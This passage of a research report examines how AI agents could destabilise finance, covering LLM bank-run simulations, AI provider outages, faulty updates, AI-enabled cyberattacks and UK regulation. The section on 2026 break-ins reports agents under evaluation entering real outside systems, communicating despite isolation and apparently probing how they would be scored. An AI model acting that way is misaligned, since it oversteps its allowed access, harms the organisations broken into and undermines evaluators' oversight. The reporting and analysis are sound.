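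Seven LLMs played five games each, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 games, or 77%. It failed every time with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash. It survived every time with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and in three of the ten games played by Qwen 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3 combined.

Asking agents for probabilities probably made failure more likely. An agent that reports a 7% chance of withdrawing in every round has a 58% chance of having left by the end of the twelfth. If all fifteen agents do this, about 8.7 units leave on average, and the bank fails. A person who is slightly uneasy about a bank, by contrast, usually does nothing. The random draws can't explain everything, however, because the agents' average reported probability of withdrawing climbed towards 53% as the games went on.

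The result also held when the researchers gave the bank more cash and better-paying assets and ran the game again with four of the models. If nothing else changed, the stronger bank could have lost about three quarters of its deposits and survived, but it still failed in 17 of 20 games.

### Eight lenders and one borrower

Many borrowers rely on short-term loans that they expect lenders to renew, as hedge funds do when they finance government bonds in the repo market. In FRAIL's version, eight lenders have each lent 1 unit to a borrower for up to seven rounds. The loans earn 2% a round, so a lender who waits until the end gets 1.149. The borrower has only 0.2 units of cash. Its other assets have a face value of 9.5 and pay out between rounds 4 and 7. If it sells them early, it gets 0.70 per unit.

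Two loans come due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. When its loan comes due, a lender can ask for its money back or renew for one round and face the same choice again. All eight lenders know the schedule and how many rounds remain.

The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 games (83%), and in 26 of those it did so before its first assets paid out. It could fail this early because repaying any two of its eight lenders before round 4 made it insolvent. If both lenders due in round 1 ask for their money, for example, the borrower owes them 2.04 but has only 0.20 in cash, so it has to sell assets with a face value of 2.63 to raise the rest. That leaves 6.87 in assets to cover the 6.89 it has promised the other six lenders. The bank, by contrast, could survive losing more than half its deposits.

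DeepSeek's agents had never let the bank fail, but they lost every one of these games. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the borrower from failing in three games out of five, even though it had lost every bank. A good result in one kind of simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

FRAIL also includes a crowdfunding game, in which fifteen backers can fund a project and get their pledges back if it never starts. The project went ahead in 77% of games without any help. A backer who hesitates doesn't damage what the others already have, unlike a depositor who withdraws from a bank that has to sell assets at a loss.

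### Commitments to stay

The researchers then let the agents promise to leave their money in place, and the software blocked withdrawals of committed money. The researchers tried three arrangements, which differed in who started them and how an agent could get out.

- With paid commitments, the bank or borrower offers individual agents extra money for a binding promise to stay for a fixed time. It pays only if it survives.
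- With agreements, the bank or borrower asks for the same promise without paying. An agent that signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
- With coalitions, the depositors or lenders organise themselves. Members can see one another's balances and can vote to announce the group's total to outsiders. Leaving takes several rounds in the bank game, and nobody can rejoin.

| Arrangement | Banks that failed | Borrowers that failed |
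|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 27 of 35 | 29 of 35 |
| Paid commitments | 16 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| Agreements | 10 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
| Coalitions | 9 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

Coalitions did best for banks, cutting failures from 77% to 26%, and agreements did best for borrowers. The two differed by only one game for banks and two for borrowers, which is too little to settle the ranking. The ranking held when the researchers repeated the games under easier and harder financial conditions, though only with four models. The differences between models were much larger. With coalitions, the two GPT models saved the bank in only one of ten games, while the other five models saved it in all 25.

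Paying for promises worked least well because the promised payments count as debts. Offering a lot for loyalty brings a bank closer to insolvency, so the agents playing the bank made few offers. Committed money averaged 8.9 units with payments and 11.9 with coalitions.

The timing of commitments mattered most. Across the pooled games, 82% ended well when agents had committed more than 45% of the money within the first three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. The researchers attribute this to confidence, because agents that see a large committed total expect the bank to survive and stay too. In the bank game with coalitions, the probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% among agents that had not joined, whereas it reached 53% among agents in the game without any commitments.

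Part of the effect is arithmetic. The bank fails only after losing 8.48 units, so it can't fail once agents have locked in the other 6.52. Coalition members locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. The experiment doesn't separate this protection from the reassurance that commitments give. Agents also had more recent information when commitments were possible, because they saw announcements before making that round's decisions but saw the bank's ordinary figures a round late.

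Banks already sell something similar with fixed-term accounts, whose customers give up quick access to their money in return for more interest. Commitments to leave money in a bank are harder to arrange in time once a crisis has begun. In March 2023, a group of large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic after its customers had begun to leave, but it still failed. If many customers' agents could withdraw within an hour, a bank would need to have such commitments in place before any bad news arrived.

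### Leaving an investment fund

An agent might also run because of how it learned, even when no other agent's behaviour gives it a reason to. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared LLMs with programs that use Q-learning, the simple form of reinforcement learning in the collusion experiments, in a game where the right answer is sometimes certain.

Fifty investors hold one share each in a fund. Twenty of them never sell, and the other thirty choose between cashing in their share for 1 and keeping it. The fund sells assets at a discount to pay those who leave, so each departure costs the others something. An investor who stays receives

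2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *W* is the number who leave and *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1.0 if 20 leave and 0.79 if 29 leave. Staying is therefore right only if fewer than 20 others go. Below *θ* = 0.5 everyone should leave, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay even if all the others leave. Between those levels, either a full exit or no exit can sustain itself, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

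#### Programs that learn from losses

The researchers trained the Q-learning programs for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. In the basic game, the programs all left when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above that, as a player might if it expected the others to be equally likely to leave or stay.

The researchers then changed how the fund paid without changing what it paid on average. With probability *θ* it paid out in full, and otherwise it paid nothing to those who had stayed. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average, should behave as before. But the Q-learning programs left the fund at levels of *θ* where staying was clearly better, even above 0.77. Over long training, staying was stable only when *θ* was 1, which made default impossible.

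Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. At *θ* = 0.8, with everybody staying, a share pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, or 1.6 on average. The programs give each new result a weight of 10%, so one default cuts their estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 for leaving. The chance of five straight defaults is only 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough that such a run is likely. The program then leaves, and its estimate stays too low because it tries staying less and less often as training goes on. The same thing happened with large orders in the noisy collusion experiments.

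The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, contrasts this "lose-lose" outcome, in which every program earns less than it could, with algorithmic collusion. In collusion, the programs learn an arrangement that profits them all.

When a defaulting fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing, again with the same average return, the programs began to stay at a level of *θ* about 0.2 lower, and they no longer left when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Slower learning delayed the exit but did not prevent it. The programs ran more when the fund could run out of cash, so that some investors who tried to leave got nothing. In this version, where all the investors could leave, the level of *θ* at which they began to stay rose from about 0.85 to 0.95.

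This evidence applies to programs that learn by trial and error from their own losses and gradually stop experimenting. A firm could keep its program experimenting in a simulator, where mistakes lose no real money. The danger is greater for a program that learns from real results, because it must risk money each time it tests whether something that caused losses before has become safer.

#### LLMs that disagree with themselves

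The LLM investors were thirty separate copies of DeepSeek R1, each of which read the rules and decided once whether to stay or leave. There were three runs at each level of *θ*. All the copies left when *θ* was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above 0.77. Default risk made almost no difference, because the copies calculated and compared average payoffs.

Between those levels, identical copies given the same instructions made different choices. The researchers used another LLM to classify the copies' written reasoning. At *θ* = 0.55, some copies expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for all, and stayed. The copies that left assumed that the rest were equally likely to stay or leave, expected a general exit, or planned for the worst case. The rules gave them no reason to prefer one of these approaches, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change a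 copy's choice.

Less exact information made the LLMs more predictable. When each copy saw a slightly different estimate of *θ* instead of the true value, all thirty concluded that the others would leave below some cut-off. The cut-off they acted on was close to the one theory predicts, about 0.57. With a true *θ* of 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed because they had received different estimates. Private research at different firms might similarly make real agents' behaviour easier to forecast, though not necessarily calmer.

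Models given the same information trade alike, as found earlier, because their judgments about whether a share is cheap are similar. But identical LLMs split here because their choice depends on what others will do, and such a choice may have no single right answer.

Disagreement also protects a bank less than it protects a market. An agent that disagrees with the sellers of a share can buy it and support the price, but a depositor that disagrees with those withdrawing can only keep its own money in the bank. In the fund game, each investor decided once, so a partial exit reduced the others' payoff only slightly. At *θ* = 0.6, ten departures lower the payoff for staying from 1.2 to about 1.13. In FRAIL, withdrawals added up over twelve rounds, and every agent saw them before deciding again. A run can therefore build without all the agents reacting to the same news at the same moment.

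### Panic that spreads from one bank to the next

Real depositors also talk to each other, and some have accounts at several banks. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) added both features. It simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank in March 2023, each with fifty depositors played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Each round represents about four hours. A depositor sees the bank's finances, a figure for the bank's risk of default, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous round, and posts from its contacts. It also knows whether its money is insured. It then leaves its money in the bank or withdraws it, and can write a post. The researchers used tweets from March 2023 to set how widely posts spread.

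In the full LLM simulation that the researchers report in detail, Silicon Valley Bank failed first, First Republic followed and the regional bank survived. This outcome matches history but is poor evidence for the model, because the researchers built much of the result into the simulation. They scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline, gave First Republic weaker figures than the regional bank, and set a separate level of withdrawals at which each bank counted as failed.

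In that simulation, 81% of uninsured individual depositors withdrew, and so did 35% of insured ones, who had little reason to. One run of an old, small model is too little evidence to reject the argument that deposit insurance would restrain ordinary customers' agents. But the result is a reason to test whether an agent takes insurance into account when its instructions and its contacts' posts are full of warnings.

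The study's main contribution is to separate the links through which panic could reach First Republic, by switching each link on and off and running every combination twenty times.

| Links switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Spread of fear about Silicon Valley Bank | 5% |
| Contacts among each bank's own depositors | 5% |
| Depositors shared between banks | 20% |
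| Shared depositors and contacts | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Links that did little on their own were dangerous together, because shared depositors carried the panic to First Republic and their contacts there spread it. Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point, with First Republic going from usually surviving to usually failing when the strength with which fear spread from Silicon Valley Bank reached about 0.10. They estimate that this strength was 0.30 in the real episode. The tipping point looks less sharp next to the table, in which First Republic failed in 65% of runs without any such spread.

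Replacing the LLM with a simple formula produced much the same pattern, so the result comes more from the connections between depositors than from the way an LLM reasons. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a shared depositor may be a shared assistant. One product with customers at a hundred banks would connect all the banks, even if no customer had accounts at more than one.

### How much the simulations can show

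FRAIL's failure rates are not forecasts, because the researchers chose the numbers so that a group that stayed together would succeed comfortably and a group that did not would probably fail. That is a sensible way to compare arrangements, but the 77% partly reflects the bank they chose. Real banks also have insured depositors and a central bank behind them. The agents in these games control all the money. If they held 30% of the deposits in FRAIL's bank, they could withdraw all of it and the bank would still survive, as long as the human depositors stayed.

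Every role in a FRAIL game ran on the same model, including the bank when it could make offers. Nobody knows how agents running on different models would behave together. A few DeepSeek agents that always stay might reassure the others, or the others might leave anyway. The fund game also did not mix its two kinds of investor.

The samples are small. The researchers calculate that a model that failed all five of its games could still have a true survival rate as high as 43%, and one that survived all five could have a rate as low as 57%. The finding that runs are common across several models is much better supported than any comparison between two of them. The LLM results in the fund game come mainly from one model released in 2025. Anand and colleagues (2025) include a check with other LLMs in their December 2025 slides, but the published paper leaves it out.

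The wording of a game also affects how agents behave. When Anand and colleagues described the same game in neutral terms, with no mention of funds or money, the LLMs left less often. They suspect that training makes LLMs cautious when a question is about money. FRAIL's reminder about heavy withdrawals may have pushed its agents towards leaving. No real savings were at stake in any of the games, and no agent had an owner who would be angry about a lost deposit or a needless transfer at night.

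FRAIL and the fund game have no human group to compare with, so it is hard to say whether AI agents would be worse than people. People in laboratory bank-run games often withdraw too, and more often in large groups. Hansen and Lee's herding experiment does allow a comparison, because it repeated a test previously run on finance professionals. Rajan and Ruaño checked their LLM against one laboratory study. As the bank in the test became more fragile, the LLM shifted towards safety, as people had, but its answers varied less than theirs. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, by Kazinnik, checked simulated depositors against human benchmarks before using them to test how a bank's messages affect withdrawals after a viral panic post.

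A simulation can mislead even when its group-level results match human behaviour. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine LLMs with people in a repeated game in which players choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Cooperation among agents using the best-matching model fell early on and then steadied, as it did among people, but the model did not consistently match human behaviour in finer detail. This mismatch matters most when LLMs stand in for human depositors. A study of AI agents themselves doesn't need them to behave like people, but it does need a human comparison to show that agents add to the danger.

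Comparisons within each study are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the agents, wording and stakes stayed the same while one feature changed. They show that early commitments prevented many failures, smaller losses on default made the Q-learning programs less likely to run, and the same LLM's decisions could lead one institution to survive and another to fail.

### What a better test would include

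A better experiment would put different models in the same game, including agents whose owners had given them different goals. It would vary the share of the money that agents control, to find the share at which people can no longer keep the bank stable. People would play with the same screens and payoffs as the agents, both in all-human groups and alongside agents. Agents would choose an action directly in some games and report a probability in others. Comparing the two would show how many failures the random draws had caused.

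The simulated bank would need the protections that real banks have. Researchers could add deposit insurance, daily transfer limits and a central bank that lends against good assets, first separately and then together. They could also test the effect of announcing a large committed total without locking any money, and of locking money without announcing it. A few games with small sums of real money would test whether invented stakes had made the agents careless.

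Most importantly, simulations should include some unsound banks. The bank and borrower in FRAIL's games could always have survived, so every exit counts as a mistake. But an agent that leaves a failing bank early is doing its job. The most useful result would be how often agents leave sound banks and how often they leave unsound ones, compared with the same rates for people.

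## Outages and attacks that hit many firms at once

Banks and trading firms can get into trouble when the technology they rely on fails, even if no one decides to sell or withdraw. If many firms rely on the same technology, they can all lose it at once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems was her "most proximate" financial stability concern.

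If an AI provider has an outage or withdraws a model, every agent running on the affected model stops. If it sends out a faulty update, the agents keep working but behave badly. Attackers can also use AI agents to break into banks, payment systems or their suppliers. Outages and faulty updates are dangerous only to the extent that finance relies on AI, but attackers can use AI agents against a bank that has none. An attack could therefore cause a crisis even if agents controlled very little money, whereas every other pathway requires them to control substantial sums, which has been the hardest condition to meet.

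### When agents stop together

Financial firms buy much of their technology from a few companies, and they also have few advanced AI models to choose from. A firm can arrange a backup model from a second supplier, but this helps less if many firms do the same. Suppose three suppliers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the industry's requests. If the largest one fails, the other two would have to handle twice as many requests within minutes. Without that much spare capacity, they would slow down or fail, even for firms that had arranged a backup. Two suppliers may also rent computers in the same data centre, so a firm that uses both could lose both at once.

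An outage's effect on a market depends on what the agents were doing. If they were selling in a panic, it would work like a trading halt. If they were buying, or quoting prices at which others could trade, it would remove liquidity. In the earlier example of forced selling, it took five funds to start a spiral. If agents on one model had provided 40% of the buying, an outage would make each sale move the price about 1.7 times as far, and three funds would be enough. Staff would also have to take over the agents' positions by hand.

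The ChatGPT outages mentioned earlier only made prices adjust to news more slowly. They mostly affected people who used ChatGPT as a reading aid, so they are weak evidence of how an outage would affect a market where agents place the orders.

Suppliers may also stop a service on purpose. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warned in July 2026 that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, as a break-in at the supplier could. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model has good reason to switch the model off immediately, even if its customers are dealing with a market fall.

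In a recent supplier failure, a power problem shut down one zone of Google Cloud's London infrastructure at 6:08 am GMT on 20 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). The outage lasted 7 hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 Google products, EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026) reports. The financial app Revolut listed 27 services as partly unavailable in Singapore, and Lloyds and HSBC reported that UK customers had trouble getting into their accounts.

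It is unclear how much of this disruption Google's outage caused. A Reuters source linked Revolut's problems to the outage, but InternetUA's *Збій Google Cloud у Європі порушив роботу банківських застосунків і сервісів* (2026) points out that customers' complaints about other companies don't prove that the same fault was responsible. Google advised its cloud customers to move their work to another zone or region, but only firms with a working backup could do that quickly.

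The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cited the Google outage and a recent one at Microsoft as examples of how disruption at a single provider can affect many firms. It also judged that the UK financial system had been resilient. The Google outage had an obvious physical cause and ended the same day, so customers had little reason to doubt that their money was safe.

### When an update goes wrong

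CrowdStrike sells security software that many banks, airlines and hospitals use. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and stopped them from restarting. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, fewer than 1% of all those running Windows. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which took days. Staff at some banks could not log in, and the London Stock Exchange's service for company announcements temporarily stopped publishing. Share trading continued in London and New York, and no bank run or funding crisis followed.

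The damage was limited partly because crashed computers can't trade. Knight Capital's faulty program did more harm to its owner because it kept trading, but no other firm ran it. After a faulty update to a widely used AI model, agents at hundreds of firms might keep trading with worse judgment.

Staff would probably take longer to notice such a fault. If an updated model began to misread routine bank notices, as in the earlier example, each firm's agents would give plausible explanations for their trades. A manager who checked the market would find other firms' agents selling too, which would seem to confirm that the trades were sound.

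Firms can reduce this danger by staying on an old version until they have tested the new one, and suppliers can release updates to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike began doing after its outage. But Breeden warned that attackers can study a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs, so firms that delay installing it are exposed. The Bank of England expects advances in AI to require more frequent software updates, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. Firms that install more updates with less testing are more likely to suffer another failure like CrowdStrike's, so AI-enabled attackers could contribute to an outage without breaking into any systems.

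### When attackers use AI agents

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) report in the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model specifically for these abilities and that they came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Other developers could therefore produce similar models without intending to.

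A month later, on 7 May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned that extreme losses from cyberattacks could cause funding strains, raise doubts about firms' solvency and disrupt wider markets. The IMF's concern is that banks use the same operating systems, cloud services and payment networks, so one flaw can expose many of them. AI makes such flaws quicker and cheaper to find, so attackers could hit many banks at once before firms install a fix.

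The IMF said the danger was limited because few people had access to the strongest models and because specialised financial software was harder to attack than widely shared open-source code. It expected both protections to weaken quickly. Breeden estimated that open models, which anyone can download, may lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months. That would bring open models to the level of Mythos Preview between August and December 2026, counting from April. The Financial Policy Committee noted in November that open models had continued to advance and that users can disable their safeguards more easily.

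The IMF's warning describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate its probability. Two years earlier, the IMF had found that cyber incidents had not yet become systemic, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). But the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to CMS's *ESRB*.

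#### The break-ins of 2026

Several developers confirmed in 2026 that AI agents had entered outside organisations' real systems during security tests. These agents were not working for criminals.

| Developer | What happened | Who confirmed or investigated it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In July, agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI, which called it a "warning shot", and the independent evaluator METR |
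| Anthropic | Claude models entered real outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic, in disclosures from 30 July to 9 September |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | Meta, as CNN reported in August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Google, as The Indian Express reported in September |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but were communicating. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. In Anthropic's tests, the models were told that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic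 judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

These incidents show that agents can enter real companies' systems, which tests on simulated networks could not show. They are weaker evidence on whether an attacker could stop a large bank, since banks spend far more on security than most firms and an intruder may not be able to reach the payment systems. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, warned G20 finance ministers about AI and cyber risk in August. Breaches of companies by agents were part of the background to that warning, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026).

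The Financial Policy Committee concluded from the year's incidents that the risk of agents departing from their owners' aims grows as they take on more complex tasks with little supervision. A bank could cause this kind of accident by giving its own security agents broad access to search for flaws.

### From failed computers to missed payments

A computer failure becomes a financial problem when it leaves a firm unable to pay. On 21 November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering US government bonds to buyers. The bank still had to pay for bonds arriving from other firms, but it received no cash for those it could not deliver. By the end of the day it had borrowed about $23 billion from the Federal Reserve. The bank was solvent, and it soon repaired the fault and repaid the loan.

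A bank that can receive payments but not send them drains money from the banks that keep paying it. Suppose ten banks each pay every other bank £0.1 billion an hour, and one of them loses the ability to send. The other nine keep paying it and get nothing back. If each has £0.5 billion to spare, all nine run out after five hours, with £4.5 billion stuck at the bank that failed. They can stop paying it once they know about the fault, but banks that are unsure may delay payments to everyone.

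In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used data on payments between US banks to estimate how an attack on one bank would affect the others. An attack that disabled any one of the five most active banks would affect 38% of the network on average. If other banks reacted by hoarding cash, the missing payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output.

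Margin calls leave less time to recover from an outage. A fund that owes its lender cash by noon may have the money but be unable to send it because its bank is offline. Without knowing whether the fund has a computer problem or no money, the lender must either wait or treat the missed payment as a default and sell the fund's bonds. If hundreds of borrowers miss the same deadline, even lenders that choose to wait may run short of cash.

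In November 2023, a ransomware attack stopped the US broker of the Chinese bank ICBC from settling trades in US government bonds. The broker temporarily owed BNY Mellon about $9 billion, many times its capital, Reuters reported, and ICBC had to put in more money. The trouble did not spread because only one firm was offline and it had a parent with enough money to support it.

An outage can then make customers lose confidence in their bank. They can't withdraw money while the banking app is down, so the danger of a run comes when service returns, especially if they suspect that the bank used a "technical problem" as an excuse. Past evidence is mildly reassuring, as the IMF's 2024 study found no major run after a cyberattack, only modest withdrawals from smaller US banks.

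Failures at the centre of the payment system have also ended without a crisis. The Bank of England's settlement system, which completes CHAPS payments, stopped for several hours in August 2023. In February 2025, the euro area's TARGET services failed for much of a day, and some people received wages and benefits late. Adrian and colleagues cite both as evidence that operational disruption can spill into core markets. Both recovered quickly, and banks trusted the records when the systems reopened.

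An attack that altered records would be more dangerous than one that only shut down computers. A bank that does not know who owns what cannot safely reopen, and a central bank would struggle to tell whether that bank was solvent. The Financial Policy Committee raised a related concern that if attackers used advanced AI or quantum computers to defeat encryption, people could lose confidence that contracts and payments were genuine.

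Leverage and short-term funding would determine how far such losses spread. An eight-hour outage when markets are calm would mostly delay payments. The same outage during the 2022 gilt crisis, when pension funds had days to find cash, could have forced many more asset sales.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same abilities. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave technology and financial companies access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could find weaknesses before attackers did. OpenAI offered a restricted version of GPT-5.5 to defenders. In July 2026 the Bank of England started a forum in which the most important UK-based financial groups share what they learn from using advanced models.

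AI can also detect unusual activity and isolate affected computers faster than staff can. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's estimate that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others in the network, 65% faster than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming figures, but even if the true average were twice as long, a team that needs an hour to assemble would be too late.

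Finding a software flaw protects a bank only if the bank installs a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose 20 banks use the same software and each has a 95% chance of installing the fix in time. The chance that all 20 are protected is only 36%, but on average just one is exposed, which the financial system can probably handle. If each bank's chance is 50%, an average of ten are exposed at once. AI's benefit to financial stability therefore depends on how fast the slower firms install fixes. These may be small suppliers or firms in poorer countries that lack access to the best defensive models.

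The Bank of England said in July that it was unclear whether better AI helped attackers or defenders more, teiss reports. The advantage may change over time. Old software contains many undiscovered flaws, which favours attackers while firms are still finding and fixing them. Once most are fixed and AI checks new code before release, attacks could become harder than they were before.

### The UK regime for critical third parties

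Banking regulators have traditionally supervised banks, not the companies that sell technology to them. A bank that pays for a second cloud supplier bears the whole cost, while other banks share the benefit when it stays open, so banks may spend too little on backups. In 2021 the Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created a regime for critical third parties in 2023. The regime's rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to companies the Treasury designates, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

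The Treasury designated the first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, in July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). These five supply investment, data and payment services. BlackRock's Aladdin platform, for example, helps other institutions manage their investments. The Bank of England, its supervisory arm the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the designated companies.

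Their powers cover only the services on which the financial system depends, not the companies' whole businesses. Designation is not a licence, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Google had been under the regime for three months when its London zone lost power, so oversight does not prevent every outage. It is more useful for requiring suppliers to prepare for failures and recover from them.

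None of the nine companies is primarily a developer of AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer models through their cloud services, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The law does not cap designations, though the Treasury expects to make few. In November, the Financial Policy Committee judged that the regime "would only partially address some risks relating to frontier AI". The committee promised further work on the systemic risks that AI providers pose.

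The committee did not spell out the gaps, but the regime's design suggests where they are. Its purpose is to keep services running, which a model could do while giving every bank the same bad advice. The regime also does not cover an attacker who downloads an open model, or agents being tested by a developer that sells nothing critical to UK finance. Regulators still do not fully know which firms depend on which suppliers. New reporting rules that start on 18 March 2027 should help them find common dependencies.

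Better recovery would reduce some of the remaining risk, whoever caused the failure. The Bank of England and the industry are identifying the minimum set of payments and market functions that must continue after a severe disruption, starting with retail and wholesale payments and gilt settlement. Breeden has asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. She also raised the possibility of letting one bank take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. Such arrangements are expensive, and the second bank would need up-to-date records of the first bank's customers, which creates another shared system to protect.

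## How central banks, the IMF and economists judge the risk

The IMF in 2024 and the Bank of England in 2026 both judged that AI posed a small risk to the financial system for now, and both expected that risk to grow. Authorities and economists agree less on where the risk lies. Some economists worry most about how AI systems would behave in a panic, while the official warnings of 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks and firms' reliance on the same suppliers. Much of the evidence is theoretical or predates agents that can place trades.

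### Old causes, faster crises

Danielsson and Uthemann, economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, argue that AI would make financial crises faster and more severe but adds no new cause. In their view, crises since 1763 have had the same three causes, which AI would act on: too much borrowing, a rush for cash in bad times, and markets so opaque that lenders can't tell who is in trouble.

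Their model starts from the choice between staying and running described earlier, in which staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. The system's resilience, *θ*, is the share of investors who have to run to cause a crisis. An investor at the tipping point has no idea how many others will run, so every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The chance that too few run to cause a crisis is then *θ*, and staying is worthwhile only if *θ* × *b* is more than *c*. The tipping point is therefore

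*T* = *c*/*b*.

If the payoff is four times the cost, *T* is 0.25, so a system survives if it can withstand the exit of 30% of investors but not if it can withstand only 20%.

AI systems probably estimate this resilience more accurately than people do. Better estimates don't move the tipping point, but they make investors react more uniformly. When investors have only rough estimates, some run needlessly from a system with a resilience of 30%, and some stay in one with 20%. With near-perfect estimates, they all stay in the stronger system and run from the weaker one. A small drop in resilience can then take a system from no withdrawals to a complete run, which is why Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to become more abrupt.

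Investors also watch public signals, such as share prices and news. If these signals are precise enough relative to each investor's private information, there is no longer a single tipping point. The same system can then survive or collapse depending on what investors expect each other to do, which economists call multiple equilibria. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to put more weight on public signals because the systems have similar designs and firms buy data from the same few vendors.

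This partly conflicts with their point about accuracy. If AI also gives each firm better private information, it pushes the system back towards a single tipping point. Similarly, in the ECB researchers' fund game, copies of one LLM became more predictable once each received its own estimate. The theory can't show which effect is stronger.

Speed enters the model as a better chance of getting out. A person who tries to leave succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI system always succeeds. If AI systems make up a share *μ* of investors, the tipping point becomes

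*T* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*].

If *p* is 0.6 and *c*/*b* is still 0.25, *T* is 0.15 with only human investors, 0.18 when AI makes up 30% of investors, and 0.25 when AI has replaced them all. A system that could withstand the exit of 17% of investors would therefore be safe with only human investors but unsafe once AI reached 30%, even with the same finances. *T* rises because more of those who try to leave succeed, which gives the others more reason to leave too.

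The formula supports the claim that AI makes runs more likely in systems that are already weak. It does not include time, however, so the claim that a crisis could shrink from days or weeks to minutes or hours rests on separate reasoning about how quickly computers trade.

Danielsson and Uthemann's warning about deliberate misinformation, described earlier, rests on the same tipping point. Their remaining premise is that firms trust AI more as it succeeds, giving it simple, repetitive tasks first and more important ones later. This may continue until AI makes decisions that matter most in a crisis, for which past data are the poorest guide. The responses of governments and central banks are especially hard to learn from data, because officials change, keep their intentions vague and often don't know what they will do.

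People also have little experience of crises, so this premise needs a comparison between AI and human decisions, which the two economists do not make. An AI system that is bad at predicting a government's response might still do better than a frightened fund manager. The premise is more convincing as a warning about how firms come to trust AI systems, because good results on ordinary days are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis.

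Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and extreme days worse. That prediction is hard to test because several years of quiet markets would fit both their theory and the view that AI is harmless.

### What the IMF found in market data

For chapter 3 of the October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, IMF staff interviewed market participants and regulators and looked for signs of AI in trading records, patents and job advertisements. They judged the risks to financial stability to be contained at the time and expected major changes only in the medium to long term.

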